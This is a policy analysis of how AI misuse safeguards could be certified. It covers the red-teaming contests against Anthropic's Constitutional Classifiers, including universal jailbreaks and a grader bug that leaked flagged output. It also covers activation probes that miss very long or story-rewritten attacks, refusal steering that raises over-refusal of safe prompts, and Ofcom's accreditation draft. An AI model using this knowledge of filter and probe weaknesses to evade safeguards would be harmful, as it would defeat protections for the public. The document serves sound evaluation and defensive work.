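A pass mark in hours would need some link between hours and harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the institute's staff, shows how a hypothetical developer might make that link. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester then tries to get answers to them, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. Because real bans would interrupt the work, the developer just tells testers when it would have banned them. For each of these bans, it adds time to the tester's score, based on how long a separate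 team needed to get round the identity checks. If a tester works for 30 hours and triggers four bans, each worth five hours, the result is 50 hours.

The developer next estimates how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. It makes these estimates with and without the assistant, and the difference is the added risk. If the assistant would save a novice 100 hours of research but takes 150 hours to jailbreak, it offers little help. The method gives a committee a reason to choose one number of hours over another, but the estimates of willingness come partly from expert surveys. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from the same year, likewise concludes that developers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability but need more research to relate that difficulty to overall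 risk.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

The best-documented test of attacker effort targeted Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the pair of filters for requests and replies introduced earlier. Anthropic used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples from the written rules, then translated the examples and reworked them in the style of known attacks. It trained the filters on these examples. The reply filter can stop a reply before it is finished.

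Anthropic tested different versions in different ways, and summaries that quote "3,000 hours" beside the low refusal rate mix two of them up.

| | Bounty programme | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Early prototype | Later version, chemical weapons | Demonstration, chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active testers | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 people |
| Effort | About 4,700 hours | None by people | About 3,700 hours |
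| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 86% without the filters | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
| Cost to users | About 44% of ordinary traffic refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points, computing cost up by 23.7% | No figure published |

In the bounty programme, testers had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on the task (90% confidence interval). They acknowledge that the estimate may be too high, because they calibrated it with testers' own reports. None of the 113 submissions answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. That result is impressive, but the prototype refused nearly half of ordinary conversations, which would make it useless in a product.

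The later version solved the refusal problem, and Anthropic notes that the small rise in refusals was not statistically significant. However, the block rate of over 95% was measured on generated prompts. These included techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, which made the test harder, but the prompts could not change in response to the filters.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It points out that its automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. It also left the filters unchanged all week, though in a real product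 it could have fixed them.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,700 hours in the first contest and one in 3,700 hours in the second, but these numbers are too small to show that the second system was weaker. If testers found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in 4,700 hours about 28% of the time. The 3,700 hours is the total for all 339 people, and whoever succeeded did so within a week of the start. A standard should require the laboratory to report each tester's own time along with the total, because a large crowd can spend thousands of hours on a filter that one skilled person could defeat in a weekend.

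The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal, writing that a partial jailbreak, one that worked on some of the questions, would also have revealed worrying gaps. The data partly support him. Nine submissions to the bounty programme got at least half the detail on more than six of the ten questions, and in the public challenge 339 people got past the first question. Sharma and colleagues' reply is fair for weapons that take many steps to make, but it doesn't apply to a filter for self-harm, where one answer could be enough. A laboratory could report how many questions each tester got through, and the committee could set a different limit for each type of harm.

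The contests also exposed faults outside the filters. One submission to the bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let participants read a little more of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it. A laboratory that tested only the classifier would have missed the error.

### Who attacks, and with what tools

Effort measured in hours depends on how skilled a laboratory's testers are. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the 7 hours its experts needed. A company could exploit this by choosing a laboratory with mediocre testers, who would spend months on a weak filter and find nothing.

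A standard can limit the problem by fixing the budget and the testers' qualifications. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, does this for IT products in general. It describes the evaluator's competence and work for each task, and each certification scheme chooses the number of days. It also has rules for calculating attack potential. Each scheme has to add security requirements for its type of product, so a chatbot scheme would have to write its own.

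A fixed testing budget makes results easier to compare but limits what they can show. Suppose five qualified testers spend 400 hours on Birch's filter and find no universal jailbreak. If such testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, an average of less than about 133 hours per jailbreak. Ruling out an average of less than 400 hours with the same confidence would take about 1,200 hours of testing without a jailbreak. A certificate should therefore state the budget and the result, without claiming that the filter "withstands 400 hours of attack".

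Laboratories can also make up for a small budget by giving their testers an advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests telling them exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the cut-offs to make the system easier to attack. The first option seems better for a certificate, because the testers still attack the filter that customers will use. The paper also recommends keeping the testers separate from the team that built the safeguards, so that they don't share its blind spots.

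Testers' tools are hard to standardise. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software can search for jailbreaks, the number of hours people spend is a poor measure of how hard a system is to break, and a laboratory would do better to record the money spent and the number of queries as well. The standard could let testers use any tool available at the time, including AI models, and require the certificate to give the date of the test. Results from tests a year apart would then not be comparable, but a buyer mostly needs to know whether a filter can withstand current attackers.

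The Common Criteria already allow for this kind of progress. When evaluators assess a new product built from certified components, they normally don't re-examine weaknesses that were public before the earlier evaluation, but they must if new technology has made one of them much easier to exploit. For chatbots this exception would be the usual case, so a certificate might last six months instead of several years. Even six months is a guess, since a new tool could appear a week after the test.

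### Bounties and repairs

A permanent bounty can help measure resistance between tests. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks and also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might spend. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer can use the price as a continuous measure of the effort needed to find a jailbreak. If it fell from $50,000 to $500, the developer would know that protection had collapsed, even if nobody had yet caused harm.

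An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues point out that their testers got paid as soon as they extracted half the detail an unguarded model would give, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. Someone with a valuable jailbreak might also prefer to use it or sell it elsewhere. A standard could set a minimum reward and require the company to publish the number of valid reports, but it couldn't treat a lack of reports as proof that the safety layer resists attack.

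Once a jailbreak is reported, the speed of the repair matters as much as the hours it took to find the fault. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its models every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, and that it can always bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit, though they call the month an arbitrary placeholder. A laboratory could measure the response time directly by reporting a jailbreak through the normal channel and later retrying it. The laboratory would also need to try close variations, because a company could pass a test of the original attack by blocking only its exact wording.

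Fast repairs conflict with the rule, suggested for fixed tests, that retraining a classifier suspends its certificate. A company that retrained every day would never have a valid certificate, so the rule would give companies a reason to leave known faults unrepaired. A standard could allow emergency repairs if the company runs a short check of the false alarm rate after each one and the laboratory repeats the full test on a set date. The short check would show whether the company had stopped the attack simply by blocking more requests of all kinds.

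The certificate would also need a deadline for repairs. If Birch had seven days to fix a reported universal jailbreak and missed the deadline, the certifier would suspend the certificate until the laboratory had confirmed the repair. Seven days may be too long if the jailbreak produces instructions for making a nerve agent, and stricter than necessary if it produces insults, so the profile for each type of harm should set the deadline as well as the miss rate.

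None of this works when developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that define it) for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute explains that users can switch off separate monitoring models and cheaply remove trained refusals, and that a developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts. A certifier could still assess the filters that one company runs with such a model on its servers, but a serious attacker would download the model and run it without those filters.

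## Could interventions inside the model be certified?

A laboratory could certify some interventions inside a model if the developer gave it access to the model's internals. A probe reads the model's internal numbers and flags signs of harm, and a laboratory can count its errors as it would for a filter that reads text. Safeguards that change those numbers are harder to certify, because a change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones or make arithmetic errors. Either kind of certificate would cover one version of one model and would lapse when the developer retrained it.

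### Activations and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. A probe reads these numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it.

Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Many assume that a concept, such as "this is a request for a weapon", corresponds to a direction in that space, called a *feature*, and that a point further along the direction expresses more of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that some researchers dispute this assumption. They also explain that nobody can look up the one number for a concept, because a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers per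 token, so each number plays a part in many concepts.

### Reading, steering, splitting and retraining

A *probe* only reads. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score:

score = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. After *b* is added, σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Developers fit **w** and *b* on labelled examples. Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with **x** = (2, −1, 0.5), **w** = (1, 0.5, 2) and *b* = −1. The total would be 1.5 and the score about 0.82, so the system would flag the token at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

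*Steering* changes the activations while the model is working:

**x′** = **x** + α**d**

The direction **d** stands for a concept, and the strength α sets how far to push toward it. A negative strength pushes away from the concept. A developer could find a refusal direction by averaging the activations on requests the model refuses and subtracting the average on requests it answers. In the tiny model, steering with **d** = (0, 1, 0) and a strength of 3 would turn (2, −1, 0.5) into (2, 2, 0.5). The probe's score would then rise from 0.82 to 0.95 for the same user input. If a product uses both steering and a probe, its certificate has to specify which one acts first.

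A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that splits activations into candidate features. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers look at the texts that activate each entry and try to name it. A developer can read an entry's value, as with a probe, or "clamp" it to a fixed value. Clamping an entry to 12 amounts to steering with a strength of 12 minus its current value, so the strength varies from token to token.

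Developers can also retrain the model so that it produces different activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) names two such methods, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which make models harder to attack. This training leaves no separate component to switch off, so a tester would have to compare the model before and after it.

### An acceptance rule for one steered model

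In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse dangerous requests more often. Their experiment provides every piece of information that a certificate for steering would need.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Phi-3 Mini |
| Layer | After the sixth |
| Direction or feature | Entry 22373 of 24,576 in one saved autoencoder |
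| Strength | Clamped to 12 |
| Threshold | None, because the steering acts on every request |
| Measured effect | Refusals of unsafe prompts rise from 58.33% to 96.02% |
| Loss on harmless tasks | Refusals of safe prompts rise from 6.03% to 68.36%; score on a general knowledge test falls from 68.80% to 35.98% |

A certificate for a probe would need a threshold instead of a strength.

To find the feature, the researchers recorded which dictionary entries became active while the model refused one typical dangerous request. Fewer than 100 entries were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped each of these in turn, watched how refusals changed on 250 questions from the Wild Guard benchmark, and chose the entry with the strongest and most consistent effect. The refusal figures in the table also come from Wild Guard, so a certifier would want fresh prompts.

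The next table compares two clamp values with the unsteered model and with a written instruction to consider safety before answering. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Written instruction | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
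| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

Suppose a committee required the model to refuse at least 90% of unsafe prompts, refuse at most 10% of safe ones, and lose no more than two points on MMLU. Both clamp values meet the first requirement and fail the other two. If the committee had measured only refusals of unsafe prompts, it would have certified both values and preferred the higher one, which more than halves the model's mathematics score.

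The model never refused a question on the knowledge and reasoning tests but got more of them wrong, so a laboratory that counted only refusals would have missed the damage. The measured damage also depends on the choice of harmless task. At a clamp value of 12, the model lost 47 points on GSM8K but only 11 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer who could choose the test would choose TruthfulQA, so the committee would have to name several tests and set a limit for each.

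Some of Wild Guard's prompts imitate jailbreaks, so a steered model would probably refuse ordinary users less often than it refused these prompts. Steering also helped against attacks that build up over a conversation, reducing their average success rate from 55.92% to 32.58% at the higher setting. But the written instruction reduced it further, to 29.36%, and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

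### Damage close to the target

Developers can reduce the damage by steering only when the model's activations resemble those produced by harmful requests. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), this method raised refusals of harmful requests in all seven models tested and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged. The test was fairly easy, because the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and few of those resemble a request for a weapon.

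*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It uses 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave dangerous help, because steering has nothing to repair when a model already refuses. For each case, the researchers generated 19 harmful variants of the request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the original request and five reuse its alarming words. One score is the share of harmful versions, including the original, that the steered model refuses, and the other is the share of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse. A model that refused 18 of the 20 harmful versions and 6 of the 10 neighbours would score 90% and 40%.

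The team tried four steering methods, including a conditional one. Some suppressed the harmful variants well but also made the models refuse many of the harmless neighbours, even when the MMLU score hardly changed. Certification that measured side effects only with a general knowledge test would therefore pass a model that refuses a chemistry teacher as well as a poisoner. An acceptance rule could set a minimum for each of the two scores.

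The rule would also have to define a refusal. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) sorts a steered model's replies to harmful prompts into 91.2% explicit refusals, 4.6% changes of topic, 2.8% incoherent or cut-off text and 1.4% harmless answers. If a laboratory counted every reply without dangerous content as a success, a method that made the model incoherent would score very well.

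Steering a model for a purpose unrelated to safety can also make it less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests after being steered towards a particular output format. A developer who adds steering to a certified product to change its style would need to repeat the safety tests.

### Simple methods against autoencoders

A standard that referred to features would need methods that find them reliably. Wu and colleagues compared how well such methods detect and steer 500 concepts in two open models from Google. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines a language model's marks for whether the steered reply contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

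| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Probes detected concepts about as well as any other method, and autoencoders used with their existing labels did much worse. The detection task may have been easy, since a program that only counted words scored 0.914. A written instruction steered the model better than every method that works on activations.

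The last two rows matter most for a standard. Using labelled examples to choose features improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering very slightly worse. The linear probe ranked near the top for detection but close to the bottom for steering. A good detection score is therefore no evidence that steering along the same direction will control the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly defended autoencoders in response. They chose features by matching them to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then came close to the reference score for LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, but still scored below written instructions. Part of the earlier failure was therefore due to poor labels rather than the autoencoders. Even so, they call steering controlled damage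 and consider it less useful in products than in research. Both studies dealt mostly with ordinary topics, and a refusal feature may behave differently.

### Would a second laboratory find the same feature?

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a "seed". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shared just 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two shared 42%. When nine were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a good description doesn't show that a feature will appear again with a different seed.

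Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an old and small model, and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided that region differently each time.

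The gap between 30% and 75% is partly due to differences in the models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which is discouraging for frontier models because they would presumably need very large ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can function well even if its features aren't reproducible.

Both seed studies counted two features as the same if the angle between them was less than about 46 degrees. This is a reasonable test in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. It would be too loose for a certificate, because steering along two directions 45 degrees apart could have noticeably different effects.

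These results rule out a standard that requires developers to "clamp the refusal feature", because different laboratories may find different ones. A certificate could still cover one saved direction, which a laboratory can copy exactly and test. A committee could also require developers to use only features that reappear in nearly every run, which developers could check with Gerasimov and colleagues' method.

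### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Probes are further along. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. The table compares the paper's selected probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model asked to classify the same prompts.

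| Test set | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| *Misses* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
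| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The selected probe detected about 91% of short attacks, the same share as the language model, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It did much worse when another AI model rewrote each attack as a story. The researchers call this test adaptive, but the rewriting model got only one try and no feedback, so a patient human attacker might evade the probe more often. They acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

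The simple linear probe missed almost every attack hidden in a very long prompt because it averages the totals for all tokens before applying the threshold. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each contribute +10 and every other token contributes −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 4.5, which would clearly raise an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack. The selected probe uses the highest average within any ten neighbouring tokens, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score.

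Probes and language models also work well together. In Google's tests, the system with the lowest error relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and used the language model for the remaining 8% of prompts, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a similar arrangement. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the classifier's, weighted at 45%. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges sent to the classifier are refused, which accounts for the flag rate of 0.05% mentioned earlier. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. They found no single strategy that got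 detailed answers to all eight questions. These results are strong evidence of resistance, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the attempts would have worked on an unguarded model.

The whole system needs about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier did. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion. They also found that the probe and a text classifier overlapped less in their mistakes than two text classifiers did, so adding a probe improved the system more than adding another filter. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

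Both companies tested their own probes. But an outside laboratory could take the same kinds of measurements using the methods already described for filters, and a committee could set pass marks in the same way.

### When a certificate needs evidence about causes

Suppose Alder, the invented chatbot company, adds a probe and names its direction "intent to build a weapon". A laboratory can count the probe's misses and false alarms on labelled prompts without checking whether that name is right. If the probe actually responds to chemical vocabulary, the name is wrong, but the error rates still hold for prompts from the tested population.

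The direction's name starts to matter if Alder argues that the probe will catch attacks unlike any in the test because it detects intent rather than vocabulary. Google's simple linear probe caught 86% of short attacks but missed 99% of very long ones, so its success on short attacks did not show that it recognised cyberattacks in general. A certificate should cover only the kinds of input that the laboratory tested, whatever the developer calls the direction.

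A certificate for steering can also avoid the question of what a feature means. The laboratory runs the same prompts with steering on and off, and any difference beyond chance is an effect of the steering. The experiment directly supports a causal claim such as "With feature 22373 clamped to 12, this model refuses 96% of these prompts." It can't establish that "feature 22373 is the reason this model refuses", because that is a claim about how the unsteered model works. O'Brien and colleagues found five features that affect refusals, and they note that a feature can change a behaviour without being its only cause.

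*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows what further evidence might look like. The researchers had trained models to resist jailbreaks and extracted a direction that seemed to carry the new defence. They then ran three tests:

- They added the direction to the original model, which should make it refuse more jailbreaks.
- They subtracted it from the trained model, which should weaken the defence.
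- They added it to the original model on harmless prompts, which should not cause refusals.

Passing all three tests is fair evidence that a direction is part of the cause. When the researchers repeated the tests on four further models, they had only partial success. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, refused 53% of jailbreaks when the direction was added at a strength of 400, but the researchers inspected the replies and found that the other two tests had failed. Google's Gemma refused about 34% at a strength of only 10. Strengths aren't comparable between models, so a standard could not prescribe one number for all of them.

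A committee could leave claims about what a direction inside the model means out of most certificates. They would be worth the effort of including when no laboratory can sample the dangerous cases. For instance, a developer might say that a probe detects a model's plan to deceive its users. Few labelled examples of real plans exist, so the case for the probe would rest largely on what its direction means.

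### A new model needs a new certificate

Unlike an input classifier that reads only text, a probe depends on the chatbot behind it, because its weights fit the activations of one particular model. Retraining the model changes its activations, so a score that used to rise with talk of weapons may now rise with something else. The probe would still produce a score between 0 and 1, so the product would show no sign of a fault. Even a small update could shift the scores enough to make the threshold wrong.

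With steering, too, the direction, the strength and the damage to other abilities all depend on the model. If a developer trains a new autoencoder, the number 22373 will point to an unrelated entry. If the safeguard was trained into the model, later training for another purpose can undo it. Each new model would therefore need a new certificate, although most of the testing can run automatically and fitting a new probe takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times from different seeds and kept the best version. A certificate should cover the saved version in use, not the design, because another seed can give different error rates.

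Testers can't evaluate these interventions through a chat window, because a user sees only whether the system blocked a request, not whether the probe, the text classifier or the model's own training was responsible. To test a probe alone, the laboratory needs its score for each prompt and the threshold. To test steering, it needs to switch the steering off, vary its strength and check the saved direction against the one in the certificate. To test a safeguard trained into the model, it also needs the model from before that training, which the developer may never have released. AxBench and PatchBench could run their tests because they used open models, whose internals anyone can read and change. The developer of a closed model could instead run the laboratory's prompts itself and hand over the scores, but the laboratory would then have to confirm that the scores came from the same model,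 probe and threshold that customers use.

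## How close do existing test-based schemes come?

Several schemes examine how an AI product behaves as well as how its maker is run. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has drafted accuracy standards for software that detects illegal content online. AIUC-1, a private scheme from an insurance start-up, tests AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) by attacking them every three months. BSI, the British Standards Institution, launched a test for chatbots and similar applications in October 2026. All three come closer to testing the safety layer than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But Ofcom's draft scores the developer's evidence, so a tool with a high error rate could still pass. The other two describe their tests but give no error limit.

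Five questions help to compare the schemes: what each one tests, how it tests it, whether it has a public pass mark, whether its testers adapt their attacks, and when its results lapse.

### What Ofcom would accredit

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a social media or search service to use particular software to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. It may only require software that meets "minimum standards of accuracy", which a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice. Parliament added this step to reduce the risk that the software would wrongly flag legal content.

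Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contains the draft standards, dated 8 May. Ofcom calls the result "accreditation", but it applies to a product, so it is closer to a certificate in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. Ofcom says it knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit such tools or set minimum accuracy standards for them.

The tools check posts, images and search results, whereas a chatbot's filters check requests and replies. Some of the tools use *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Others are classifiers that judge new material, much as an output classifier does.

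The assessment is an audit. A developer answers questions about its product and sends in evidence, and Ofcom or a body it appoints grades each answer. The questions fall under 16 objectives, which the draft groups into four principles.

| Principle | Objectives | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Performance metrics, dataset quality, reproducibility, checks against expert judgement | 30% |
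| Fairness | Bias, data processing, whether people can understand the tool's decisions | 30% |
| Robustness | Secure development, stability over time, recovery from failures, reliable operation, resistance to threats | 30% |
| Maintainability | Updates, quality assurance, data retention, customer feedback | 10% |

### Eighty out of 100 for what?

Each answer earns 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or nothing if the evidence is missing or seems misleading. The assessor scores each objective as a percentage of the maximum points. A product needs at least 80 for performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle and 60 overall.

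A score of "80 out of 100 for performance metrics" measures how well the developer has documented its tests, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the tool is right 80% of the time. The draft sets no maximum false alarm rate or minimum detection rate.

In an annex of sample questions, Ofcom lists five for this objective. If the real scheme used five as well, some possible results would be:

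| Points on the five questions | Total out of 25 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 20 | 80 | Pass |
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 17 | 68 | Fail |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 20 | Fail |

The big step from 1 point to 5 works well because a developer can't pass with mediocre evidence on everything. The first row is more worrying because the zero could fall on any question, including the first, which asks for the tool's overall performance and requires the false positive rate. A developer who withheld that rate would probably lose points on other questions too, but the formula alone wouldn't prevent a pass. Ofcom could close the gap by requiring a minimum grade on that question.

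The overall score adds nothing to the test. It is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so a product that scores at least 60 on each principle must score at least 60 overall.

Full marks on the first question require independently verified results from large, diverse tests, with false positives broken down by content type, language and scenario where relevant. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented chatbot companies, submitted their weapons filters to a scheme like this. Alder pays an outside laboratory for a huge test in 20 languages, in which its filter detects 70% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Birch's filter detects 95% and wrongly flags 0.1%, but Birch ran the test itself on a small set of English prompts. Alder could get 5 points and Birch 1.

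An assessor has some grounds to mark Alder down. The objective requires the results to "demonstrate that the technology is able to detect" the content, and requires the developer to have used them to decide whether the tool is suitable for its intended setting. Full marks on the second question also require independent evidence that error rates have fallen. But each assessor would have to decide when a detection rate is too low, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether 70% is high enough.

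Without limits on false alarm rates, two developers could document rates of 1% and 0.01% equally well and get the same score, although the first developer's tool would flag 100 times as many harmless posts.

Ofcom wanted standards flexible enough for very different products. A hash-matching tool recognises copies of known files, while a tool that looks for terrorist propaganda may have to distinguish it from a news report about propaganda, so a single error limit would suit neither. The European committee faced the same problem with scanners and exam-marking software. Ofcom plans to sort applicants into categories by what they detect and where, so it could avoid the problem by setting a separate limit for each category.

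### Attackers, missing data and long studies

One robustness objective is that a tool should respond effectively to "a wide range of adversarial attacks". The assessor grades the developer's evidence but doesn't carry out attacks. The pass score for the objective is only 40%, so if it had five questions, a developer could pass with full marks on two and nothing on the other three. The developer would then need good marks for the rest of robustness, which includes secure development and recovery from failures. If each of the five robustness objectives had five questions, it would need 65 of the 100 points available on the other four. A product could therefore make up for weak evidence about attackers with strong evidence about backups, which would be inappropriate for a filter against chemical weapons.

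Developers who built a tool without access to its training data or its inputs and outputs may be unable to answer some questions. If Ofcom accepts their reasons, it leaves those questions out of the score. This seems fair to a small firm that adapts another company's model, but two of the three fairness objectives allow the exception, so the fairness score could depend only on whether people can understand the tool's decisions. Many chatbot filters are language models that someone else trained, so a committee copying the scheme would need to decide whether missing evidence should raise or lower a product's chances of certification.

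The sample questions also favour products that change slowly. A study of performance over time earns 1 point if it lasts less than six months, and Ofcom would prefer studies of more than a year. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months, so no version could be studied for six months before the next one appeared. A standard for filters like these would work better if it required repeated tests across versions.

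### Why Ofcom dropped its own tests

Ofcom originally meant the audit to be only the first stage. In December 2024 it asked for comments on adding *independent performance testing*, in which the regulator or an outside assessor would run every tool in a category on the same data. Ofcom discussed how to make the data resemble real traffic, which is mostly harmless, and its technical annexes covered ways to reduce the risk that developers had already used the test items. The second stage would have settled many of the questions involved in setting a measurable standard for filters.

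In its final advice, Ofcom recommended the audit alone, partly to avoid undue cost and complexity, according to its impact assessment. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimates what the regulator would have had to spend.

| | Audit only | Audit and independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
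| Each later year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Testing would make the first year about five times as expensive and later years about twice as expensive. The consultants expected 40 to 80 applicants per accreditation period, so the extra first-year cost would be between £12,000 and £190,000 per applicant. These are rough estimates, based on 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents.

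Much of the expense comes from the test material. Few organisations can legally handle CSEA content, and they need secure premises, legal agreements and strict access controls. A laboratory testing a weapons filter has an easier task because it can commission new requests from chemists, though it would have to keep any dangerous answers secure. Ofcom's cost figures are therefore a weak argument against independent tests of chatbot filters.

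Some respondents wanted a common test set even without independent testing. The National Crime Agency suggested that using the same data for every tool could help build trust in the assessment. Ofcom replied that if developers ran the tests themselves, nobody could easily tell whether they had done so honestly or had processed the data to improve their scores. That is a good reason to distrust any test run by a developer, including those submitted as evidence under the audit. An assessor who ran the tool on secret data would remove the doubt. One respondent pointed Ofcom to NIST's face technology evaluations and their quick turnaround, so at least some people in the field think central testing is practical.

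Before it orders a service to use an accredited tool, Ofcom expects to consider the tool's false positive rate and whether to commission independent tests on that service. Waiting until then makes some sense, since the right limit on false positives for a private messaging app may be wrong for a public video site. But a company that bought the tool voluntarily would learn little about its error rate from the accreditation. The Internet Watch Foundation and the NSPCC, two charities that work against child abuse, would like accreditation to become a publicly recognised certificate. If it did, buyers would need to remember that Ofcom states in its draft that accreditation doesn't amount to approval or endorsement.

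### When would accreditation lapse?

Ofcom accredits individual products. The safety-technology company Cyacomb argued that the law might let Ofcom accredit hash matching in general, but Ofcom refused because it wants to know that a particular developer has checked a particular product. Cyacomb also asked which changes would end a product's accreditation. In May 2026, Ofcom postponed that decision until it sets up the scheme.

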